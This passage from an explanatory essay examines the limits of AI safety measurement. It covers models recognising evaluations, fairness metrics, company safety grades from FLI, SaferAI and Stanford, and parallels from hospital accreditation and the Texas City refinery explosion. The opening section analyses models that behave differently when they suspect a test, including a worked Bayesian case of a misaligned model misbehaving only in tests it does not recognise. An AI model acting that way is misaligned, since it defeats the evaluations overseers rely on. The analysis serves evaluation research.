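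Li and colleagues also measured how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models, so the problem seems to be growing.

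It is less clear how much this recognition changes behaviour. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. The model then cooperated modestly more often with misuse and harmful instructions, and other results changed little. The model may therefore be less safe in real use than in tests. But suspicion of a test may also be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case that suspicion would protect real users too. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again found only modest effects. Li and colleagues point out that awareness can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

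Modest average effects are reassuring about most models, but they don't help much with the possibility that a particular model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance of this. Suppose also that a misaligned model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it does not recognise and never in those it does, while an aligned model never misbehaves. If *r* is the share of tests that a misaligned model recognises, its chance of passing 100 tests is

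L = (1 − 0.1 × (1 − r))¹⁰⁰

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model is misaligned after 100 clean tests is

0.05 × L / (0.05 × L + 0.95)

| Share of tests recognised | Probability of misalignment after 100 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | About 1 in 700,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 3,200 |
| 90% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 4.5% |

If the model recognises 99% of the tests, the results barely change the evaluator's estimate from the original 5%. Bringing the probability down to 1 in 700,000 would take about 10,500 clean tests. The real situation could be worse, because tests from the same set tend to be similar. A model that recognises one will probably recognise the rest, so running more adds little evidence.

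The example uses invented inputs and leaves out false alarms, where the model mistakes real users for testers. On these assumptions, a model that often made this mistake would behave well with real users too. The danger comes from a model that can tell the two apart, so the rate of false alarms matters as much as the share of tests it recognises.

### Words that people define differently

Some disagreements remain even when all the facts are known. Suppose a system decides who gets a loan in two groups of 1,000 applicants each, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B would fail to repay. In both groups, the system rejects 80% of the applicants who would fail to repay, and 80% of the applicants it rejects would have failed to repay.

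A reliable applicant is four times as likely to be rejected in group A as in group B, even though the same share of rejected applicants, 20%, would have repaid in both groups. In group A, the system rejects 500 people, 100 of whom would have repaid, which is 20% of the 500 reliable applicants. In group B, it rejects 200 people, 40 of whom would have repaid, which is 5% of the 800 reliable applicants.

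The three rates are tied together. If *d* is the share of applicants who would not repay, *c* the share of those whom the system rejects, and *v* the share of its rejections that are correct, then

share of reliable applicants refused = d / (1 − d) × (1 − v) / v × c

When *d* differs between the groups, an imperfect system that catches any defaulters cannot have all three rates equal in both groups. An evaluator can define each rate exactly, but more data won't show which of them is "fairness". In practice, a lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

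Harm raises similar problems. A question about painkillers, for example, could come from a frightened parent or from someone considering suicide. Evaluators may be able to estimate how often each kind of person asks it, but they still have to decide how many parents it is acceptable to turn away to protect one suicidal person. People who agree on the estimates may disagree about that.

### Conditions that nobody has tested

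Littlewood and Strigini warned that a product's reliability is specific to the environment in which it is used. The same operating system failed at very different rates at different sites, and engineers could not use results from one site to predict those at another. Bridge builders can test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry, but software has no general equivalent of this test.

Some conditions that affect an AI system's safety develop during use. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) discuss systems with persistent memory, in which misleading information from one conversation may affect later ones. A test that starts afresh each time would miss this. They also argue that users check a system less carefully after it has worked well for a while, so a rare mistake can do more harm in the second year than in the first. Their paper offers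 a framework and no new data, so it doesn't show how common these problems are.

Evaluators could measure much of this with longer studies, such as following a group of users for a year or testing an agent over hundreds of linked sessions. But they can't sample uses that nobody has invented, or observe how attackers respond to a safeguard before it exists. Brundage and colleagues note that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions no longer apply.

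### Safety culture and the willingness to wait

A company shows its willingness to delay a release only when a delay would harm its business. If it has never delayed one, it may have been unwilling or may have had no reason to. Even a good record covers few cases. If a company has delayed all three releases that failed its tests, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 4 in 5 chance that it will delay the next one that fails. The formula assumes the next case is like the earlier ones, but a delay may do much more harm when a rival is about to launch.

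An evaluator could run a drill with an invented test failure and see whether the news reaches the board. The drill would show whether the procedure works, but not whether the board would give up real revenue.

Safety culture, the shared habits by which staff notice and raise dangers, leaves evidence that is hard to interpret. A low number of internal warnings may mean there is little to warn about or that staff are afraid to raise concerns. Surveys can help distinguish the two if employees trust that their answers are anonymous, but frightened employees are the least likely to trust this.

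Human oversight is easier to measure than it looks. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that a company may have people review an AI system's decisions without giving them the time, evidence or authority to overrule it. A count of completed reviews would not reveal this, but an evaluator could test for it by adding known errors to the decisions under review and recording how many the reviewers catch and correct.

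### Unmeasurable, or only unmeasured?

People often call a property unmeasurable when the real obstacle is money, secrecy or lack of effort. This matters because each obstacle has a different remedy, and a company that would rather not be examined has a reason to hide which one applies.

Nobody runs 300,000 long agent tasks because it would cost too much, though better sampling methods can reduce the cost. Outsiders don't know whether a board saw the test results before a launch because companies keep this secret. The answer is probably in the company's records, and Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need access to such records and to staff. For planted errors and year-long studies of users, the main obstacle is that somebody has to do the work. Evaluation awareness is harder to classify. Researchers could at first only count a model's own remarks and now have several measures, but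 they can't yet verify what a model recognised in a particular conversation.

A smaller group of questions would remain open even with unlimited money and full access. No finite number of clean tests proves that a model never fails, and no dataset settles which definition of fairness is right. Evaluators also cannot observe the future, or a decision that a company never had to make. Evidence can still reduce the uncertainty in most of these cases, as the 3/n bound does for rare failures. A developer who wants to claim more than the evidence shows has to argue, for example in a safety case, that untested conditions should resemble tested ones.

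## How are AI companies' safety practices and governance graded?

Several groups grade AI companies on things that no test shows, such as whether a company would delay a profitable launch. They rely mostly on what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives letter grades for a company's whole approach to safety. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, gives percentages to companies' safety frameworks. Researchers at Stanford University score how much companies disclose about their *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. The rankings sometimes disagree, mainly because the groups grade different things.

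### The AI Safety Index

The institute's staff collect facts about nine companies on 37 topics, called indicators, such as the company's legal structure and whether it runs experiments on how much its model helps people cause harm. For the Summer 2026 edition, the staff used system cards, research papers, policies and news reports up to 3 June. They also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

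The staff sort this evidence into six domains and pass it to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each expert grades the companies in the domains that match their expertise, using a written scale. In governance, for example, a B means defined roles with minor gaps in enforcement or transparency, and a D means vague roles and few channels for reporting problems. Each expert decides how much each indicator counts, so one may care most about whistleblowing and another about who controls the board.

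The institute then turns the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+ and so on), averages the experts' grades in each domain, and averages the six domain scores.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
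| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

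Anthropic's overall C+ includes a D+ for existential safety, which covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. On the institute's scale, a D in this domain means the company's plans for keeping such systems under control are vague or incomplete. Without this domain, Anthropic's average would be about 2.9, a B-. The experts thought even the top three companies had no explicit strategy, and graded them above the rest only because of their research and their support of outside researchers.

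One expert also objected to the companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention." This seems a little harsh, since a company that detects a dangerous tendency before release can withhold the model. But it will do so only if someone has the authority and the will to act on the finding, which is a matter of governance.

The current harms domain is supposed to cover outcomes, but four of its nine indicators are benchmarks or sets of benchmarks. Two of them are HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, so the weaknesses of those tests affect the grades. For example, nearly every model passes many of the items in HELM Safety. The institute describes benchmark performance as a minimum, and one expert compared passing to clearing "basic functionality".

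The experts also considered reported harms, criticising xAI over reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale, and OpenAI over lawsuits about suicide and self-harm. This evidence is closer than a benchmark score to what people mean by harm, but it is hard to compare between companies. A company with many more users will probably face more lawsuits even if its safeguards are equally good.

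### SaferAI's ratings

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded only what twelve companies had promised in their safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria drawn from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 resulting scores, they published their reasoning, the passages they relied on and a suggested improvement.

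One criterion is whether a company defines, at least in words, the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. xAI got 50% because it set a threshold for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Throughout the grading, companies got less credit for writing "we may" than for writing "we will".

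Each criterion has a weight within one of four dimensions, and the four dimensions count equally.

| Company | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
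| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| All best practices combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row is for an imaginary company with the best score any of the twelve got on each criterion. It would score three times the median, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The gap is widest in governance. Risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors have long been normal in banking, so an AI company doesn't have to invent them. But seven of the twelve frameworks got 0% for internal audit, and the best score was 50%, for Microsoft. In risk analysis, the combined best is only 39%, possibly because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

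The 54% is probably somewhat too high, because the highest of twelve scores is often one where the graders were a little generous. For the same reason, the best of many private models on Chatbot Arena looked better than it was. Some of the best promises may also have been easy to make, because a company with less capable models may never have to keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers.

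Nearly all of the frameworks share some gaps. Nine companies got 0% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three got at most 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. The researchers acknowledge that this may partly reflect honest uncertainty about what would work.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has a narrower purpose. It scores companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, from how they build a model to how people use it. A company can score high by disclosing a lot, even if what it discloses is alarming.

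Researchers scored ten companies in 2023 for the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the best results were between 47 and 54 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average reached 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). The 2025 edition was also the first to change the indicators, and the researchers made several of them stricter, but the headline of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the fall as a change in the companies.

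The list of companies also changed. Four of the thirteen, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, were new. If the other nine had kept an average of 58, the newcomers would have needed an average of about zero to bring the overall average down to 40. So the returning companies must have lost points too, either because they disclosed less or because the new criteria were harder. Separating these two causes would require scoring the 2025 disclosures with the 2024 criteria.

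The researchers attribute the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. The thirteen companies disclosed little or nothing about the environmental and social impact of their models.

### Whistleblowing, from evidence to grade

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI both grade companies on how well they protect employees who report dangers, but their grades for xAI and OpenAI differ sharply.

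The Future of Life Institute begins by collecting documents. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblowing policies. Google and Meta described theirs in the survey, and the institute's staff used xAI's answers to an earlier survey. The staff then rated 29 features of each policy from 0 to 10, drawing on standards such as the EU's whistleblowing directive. They gave a feature 0 if they found no information about it.

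| Features | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting, and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

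Four of the companies look similar in this table, but their governance grades range from a B for Anthropic to a D+ for Meta, partly because the experts also considered how companies had treated employees who spoke out. Anthropic gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024, and the staff found no reported case of retaliation there. Meta went to arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir, and she now faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaks her non-disparagement agreement. The experts wrote that this conduct lowered Meta's grade.

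The experts had little evidence about some other companies. The staff found no reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but also no public whistleblowing policy. Some experts thought there was not much to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of reported cases. A lack of reported cases is as hard to interpret as a low number of internal warnings.

Stelling and colleagues used one criterion to grade whether staff can raise concerns, and looked for evidence only in each company's safety framework. They gave 90% to Anthropic, whose framework promised an anonymous reporting channel, protection from retaliation and a way to take complaints about the responsible executive to the board. xAI got 75% and OpenAI got 25%, almost the reverse of the institute's ratings.

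The ratings differ because the graders looked in different places. In its framework, xAI promises to protect employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The institute's staff also saw this promise, but they were checking for 29 features and found few of the others. OpenAI's framework contains no promise against retaliation, but its separate policy does, and the staff gave that policy full marks for its list of banned reprisals. An employee considering reporting a danger would learn more from the institute's ratings, while SaferAI's are more useful for finding out what a company has committed to in its framework, the document that new laws refer to.

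### Weakened promises to pause

A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the company can't make it safe enough. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such promises, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic still got a B-, the best grade in that domain. The experts credited its framework's detailed thresholds and threat modelling, and its accountability provisions, such as outside reviews of its risk reports.

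The companies mainly argue that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. The experts reply that if every company measures itself against the others, one that lowers its standards gives the rest a justification for doing the same. Both arguments are plausible, and both support an agreement between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a joint pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. However, all three want the other leading companies, including those in China, to stop at the same time under terms that each can verify, and nobody has defined what would start or end such a pause.

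Stelling and colleagues compared old and new versions of two frameworks and found similar changes in less prominent promises:

- Google DeepMind had named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions. The new version refers only to an "appropriate governance function".
- xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and now writes that it "may" do so.
- xAI's draft also contained specific danger thresholds. It released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, in July 2025, and the final version in August had no such thresholds.

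Neither company gave a clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or made the change so it could release a product. Anthropic did explain at length why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so people can at least argue with its reasons.

Weakened promises are hard to grade. If a company deletes a promise to pause that it would never have kept, its framework gets a lower score, but its behaviour stays the same and its public statements become more honest. However, staff, journalists and regulators can no longer hold the company to that promise. The graders are probably right to deduct points, as long as readers don't take the lower score as proof that the company has become more reckless.

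### Documents and conduct

These grades depend heavily on what companies write about themselves. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that doesn't publish its practices. It also reports that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are a poor guide to how those companies behave. Safety frameworks, which make up one of its six domains, should be treated with the same caution.

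The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the first five places, and the four that did not took the last four. Careful companies may be more willing to answer. But answering also raises the grade directly, since taking part is one of the 37 indicators and the answers can fill gaps that would otherwise lower the grade. Google, for example, has no public whistleblowing policy, and it got 5.6 out of 10 largely for what it wrote in the survey. In most cases, we can't separate these two explanations using the published grades.

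Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. Their method will give a high score to a company that writes a detailed framework and ignores it, and a low one to a company with strong internal controls but a short framework. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without the model card its framework had led people to expect. They also check only whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold far too high, or for hiring auditors who know little about AI.

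They defend this by arguing that a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, so promises that outsiders can't read don't count. This is reasonable for grading a document, but it doesn't justify using the score as a measure of how safe the company is. Grading documents also gives companies a reason to write for the graders. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The researchers disclose this, and the help may well have improved G42's framework, but the ranking can't show whether the company's practices improved too.

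This dependence on documents affects the grading of safety culture most. The institute concedes that its focus on practices it can observe and document may undervalue culture. SaferAI gave Nvidia its highest score for risk culture, 75%, for statements about building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work and holding regular safety drills. Outsiders can't tell from the framework whether Nvidia's engineers would agree with those statements, but an evaluator with access to the staff could ask them.

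### How independent are the graders?

Five companies have both a grade from the institute and a score from SaferAI for their safety frameworks:

| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | C- | 21% |
| xAI | D | 16% |

The two rankings are almost the same, but their agreement is weaker evidence for both because they weren't produced independently. The institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and also used SaferAI's evidence, so its own experts did only the grading. If SaferAI had overlooked something important, the experts could easily have missed it too.

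Most of the difference between Anthropic's B- and its 34% probably comes from the standards used. SaferAI's 100% is the highest possible standard, based on practice in industries that have managed deadly risks for decades, so even a company with all the best practices in AI would get only 54%. Anthropic's 34% is about 63% of that. The two groups also graded different versions of Anthropic's framework. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version, which still contained the promise to pause, while the institute's experts graded a later version without it.

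Other graders disagree more. AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that the other assessments also cover things like safety research and model cards, while their own covers only promises. Meta's framework was more explicit about how disasters might happen, and Google DeepMind's used more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch isn't fully independent of the institute either, because the institute used AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research for the existential safety domain.

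### Would other graders give the same grades?

Neither organisation reports how closely its graders agreed before they combined or settled their scores. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent but hides how far apart the researchers were at the start. Readers can check the published reasoning behind all 780 scores, which runs to more than 100,000 words.

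The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can see the evidence and the average grade but not how any expert used the evidence to reach a grade. Confidentiality may help the experts be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming anyone.

A single expert's opinion could change a company's letter grade. If six experts grade each domain and one of them raises a company by a full letter in one domain, the company's overall score rises by 1/36, or about 0.03. That would be enough to lift OpenAI, which scored 2.28, to a C+, which starts at 2.3. (The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.) Two such changes would lift Anthropic to a B-, but OpenAI would need about 14 to catch up with Anthropic. The order of the leading companies is therefore much more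 stable than their letter grades. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is smaller than the effect of one such change, so it is too small to be meaningful.

This calculation covers only differences within the panel. Several of its members work on existential risk, and one, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement about it. A panel of consumer lawyers might have paid more attention to lawsuits. The institute also chose to give existential safety a sixth of the total, and notes that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it. Leaving that domain out doesn't change the order of the first four companies.

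Some indicators reward agreement with a policy. Under information sharing, for example, a company gets credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could share everything it knows and still reject that proposal.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) discloses a different kind of conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, a colleague of the Stanford researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised the scores before then, and Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because AI companies want to hire many of the people who know enough to grade them.

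### Mistral's objection

NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index and told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing AI. Mistral releases *open models*, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" but got no answer to its survey.

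Mistral's criticism of some of the indicators is reasonable. One is whether a company prevents customers from training the safeguards out of its model, which a developer has little control over once people have their own copy. Another is whether it publishes the standing instructions of its deployed system, but people who download a model can write their own. The institute does give some credit for openness, since it counts downloadable models as a form of access for outside researchers.

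The objection is much weaker for the rest of the index. A company with open models can still publish a whistleblowing policy, explain how it tests for dangers before a release, and give somebody the power to stop one. These steps arguably matter more for an open model, because the developer can't recall it. Mistral also pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but Stelling and colleagues list the company among six that had not done so. Z.ai, which also has open models, answered most of the survey and came fifth, though with a score of only 0.88.

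### One grade for a whole company

These evaluations cover much that benchmarks leave out, but their makers still publish them as rankings with one overall score per company, which news reports tend to repeat. NDTV led with Anthropic's C+ and reported that all nine companies were failing on existential threats, but did not give the grades for each domain. A reader could easily conclude that Anthropic is mediocre at everything, although experts gave it domain grades ranging from D+ to B+.

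Averaging has the same drawback here as in a benchmark index, because a company can make up for a missing plan in one domain with good disclosure in another. If the institute used each company's lowest domain grade instead, six of the nine companies would fail rather than three, and Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+. That method would also be too crude, since it would give Meta and Mistral the same grade. Looking at the domain grades separately avoids both problems. An engineer choosing an employer might look first at governance, where Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C, while a government worried about losing control of AI would notice that no company got better than a D+ for existential safety.

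## Does good process lead to safe outcomes?

Anyone who grades an AI company's procedures assumes that better procedures lead to less harm. AI companies are too few and too young for a good test of this, but hospitals, oil refineries, factories and aircraft makers have worked under inspections and process standards for decades. Studies comparing some of those standards with deaths and injuries suggest that careful work reduces harm, often modestly, and that a certificate is a poor guide to whether people work carefully.

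### Hospital accreditation

US hospitals must pass an inspection to be paid by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. About three quarters pay a private organisation, usually the Joint Commission, to accredit them, and state agencies review the rest. Both kinds of inspector look mostly at structure and process, such as whether a hospital has suitable staff and policies, and less at how its patients fare.

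Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) compared the two groups in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, using 4.2 million admissions of older patients to 4,400 hospitals. They adjusted for the patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, type and location.

| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.03 |
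| Deaths within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.99 |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | Below 0.001 |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.75 |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | Below 0.001 |

The P value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. Lam and colleagues made four main comparisons, each of which could show a gap by chance, so they divided 0.05 by four and required a P value below 0.0125. The P value for the gap in medical deaths was not below 0.0125, and they concluded that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality.

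That conclusion is a bit stronger than the data support. A gap of 0.4 percentage points is four deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval of one to eight. The study can't distinguish a small but valuable benefit from no benefit.

The study also includes no uninspected hospitals. It compares two inspection systems, one run by state agencies, which visit every year without warning, and the other by the Joint Commission, which visits every 18 to 36 months. A US government patient-safety site's summary of the work of Lam and colleagues suggests that the two systems may have converged in their methods and effectiveness. If so, we should expect similar death rates even if inspection saves many lives.

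The Joint Commission's defenders point to a larger literature. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, an opinion column in the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, counts 170 studies, of which 135 were positive and four negative. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones and because, as Lam and colleagues note, much of the earlier research measured structure and process, often the same things the Joint Commission checks.

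Studies of patient outcomes are still fairly favourable to hospital accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 such studies. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported no benefit, and no study reported overall harm. Some of these studies found lower mortality in hospitals that complied closely with the standards than in hospitals that complied poorly. Compliance may therefore matter more than taking part in the programme, although well-run hospitals probably also find it easier to comply.

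Before-and-after comparisons are less affected by differences between hospitals. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*, a South Korean study of heart attack and stroke patients, found lower mortality after accreditation than before, but treatment may have improved over those years anyway.

### The week the inspectors come

The most convincing hospital study uses the timing of inspections. Joint Commission inspectors arrive unannounced, so whether a patient comes in during an inspection week is largely a matter of luck. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared about 245,000 admissions to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after.

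Of patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower during inspections, or about one fewer death per 830 patients. In major teaching hospitals, adjusted mortality was 0.38 points lower. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall in mortality was larger than 99.5% of the falls from the shuffled dates.

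This is good evidence that how staff work affects whether patients survive, because the hospitals had the same buildings, equipment and certificates in inspection weeks and other weeks. It reflects less well on accreditation, because the improvement disappeared when the inspectors left. They had seen the hospitals at their best, much as Donabedian feared. It is unclear what the staff did differently, since infections and the study's other safety measures did not change significantly.

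### Do the recommended steps save lives?

Inspectors form a general impression of a hospital, but Medicare also publishes how often each hospital takes particular steps in treating patients. The original ten steps included giving aspirin to heart attack patients on arrival and giving antibiotics promptly for pneumonia. Clinical studies had already suggested that such steps help individual patients. In *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (2006), Werner and Bradlow examined whether hospitals that took these steps more often also had lower death rates.

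*Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) uses results from 3,657 hospitals to compare a hospital at the 75th percentile of performance scores with one at the 25th. For heart attacks, the higher-scoring hospital's death rate was 0.6 percentage points lower after 30 days and 1.2 points lower after a year. The gaps were 0.1 points or less for heart failure and 0.1 to 0.5 points for pneumonia.

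Another study of the same measures sounds much more favourable, but for heart attacks, at least, the two studies differ more in whether they call the effect large than in the size they found. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *The Inverse Relationship Between Mortality Rates and Performance* (2007), researchers at Harvard found that high performance was associated with 7% to 15% lower odds of death for each of the three conditions. If 10% of patients die, odds that much lower correspond to a death rate 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points lower.

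California Healthline's *Hospital Mortality Rates Differ Little Despite Rankings* reports that a Medicare official replied to Werner and Bradlow that a study of all 22 measures then available would probably have found larger differences. That may be true, but it is an argument for better measures rather than a defence of the ones hospitals were using.

Werner and colleagues also compared the gaps in mortality with those expected from the clinical studies. For most of the heart attack measures, the gap was about three times as large as the measured treatment could explain. Hospitals that give aspirin more reliably seem to do other things well that the measures don't cover. The measures are therefore useful partly as markers of good care in general.

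A marker of good care can help someone choose a hospital, but it is a risky target for improvement. If most of the benefit comes from good habits that aren't recorded, a hospital that improves only its rate of giving aspirin will get only the smaller benefit of the aspirin itself. The same could happen with AI companies. A detailed whistleblowing policy may now be a sign of a careful company, but a careless company can quickly copy the text.

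### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of federal investigators, BP set up an independent panel to examine safety at its five US refineries. The panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker and often called the Baker Panel, visited the sites, interviewed staff, surveyed the workforce and had consultants review the engineering (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

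The panel's central distinction is between two kinds of safety. *Personal safety* concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. *Process safety* concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failing alarms, which can kill many people at once. "Process" here means the industrial process inside the plant, not the way an organisation works. BP had worked hard on personal safety and its injury rates had improved, which its managers took as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

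They were using injury rates to judge the risk of a major explosion, which injury rates don't measure. Handrails and seat belts reduce injuries but don't prevent a tower from overflowing. Injuries are also common enough to count every month, while a major explosion may not happen for decades, so they always had a recent injury figure to reassure them.

The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, made the same mistake as BP. The Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* quotes a federal investigator who said that OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. OSHA had made only one planned inspection of process safety at Texas City, in 1998.

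The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the accident itself. Workers were starting up a distillation tower when it overfilled, and the CSB's final report of March 2007 described earlier warning signs. In the previous five years, the liquid in that tower had risen above the range of its level gauge in more than three quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look at the computer records that showed it.

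BP Texas City had plenty of procedures. Staff had marked as complete an analysis of whether trailers could stand near the unit, though nobody had studied the hazard properly. They had also ticked off start-up steps they had not carried out and marked an outdated version of the start-up procedure as current. An auditor who checked only the forms would have found much of this in order. The Baker Panel similarly criticized BP's audits for concentrating on whether the legally required systems existed and not on whether they worked.

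Both investigations began after the accident, when it is easy to see which warnings mattered. The panel also found serious weaknesses at all five refineries, but the catastrophe happened at Texas City. An evaluator with the same findings in 2004 could reasonably have called all five dangerous, but probably could not have predicted which one would explode or when.

### Leading and lagging indicators

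The Baker Panel recommended that BP track both leading and lagging indicators of process safety. A *lagging indicator* records that something has gone wrong, such as an injury, a leak or a near-miss. A *leading indicator* records whether people are taking steps meant to prevent these events, such as inspecting equipment on time. The CSB compares relying on lagging indicators alone to driving with only the rear-view mirror.

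| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
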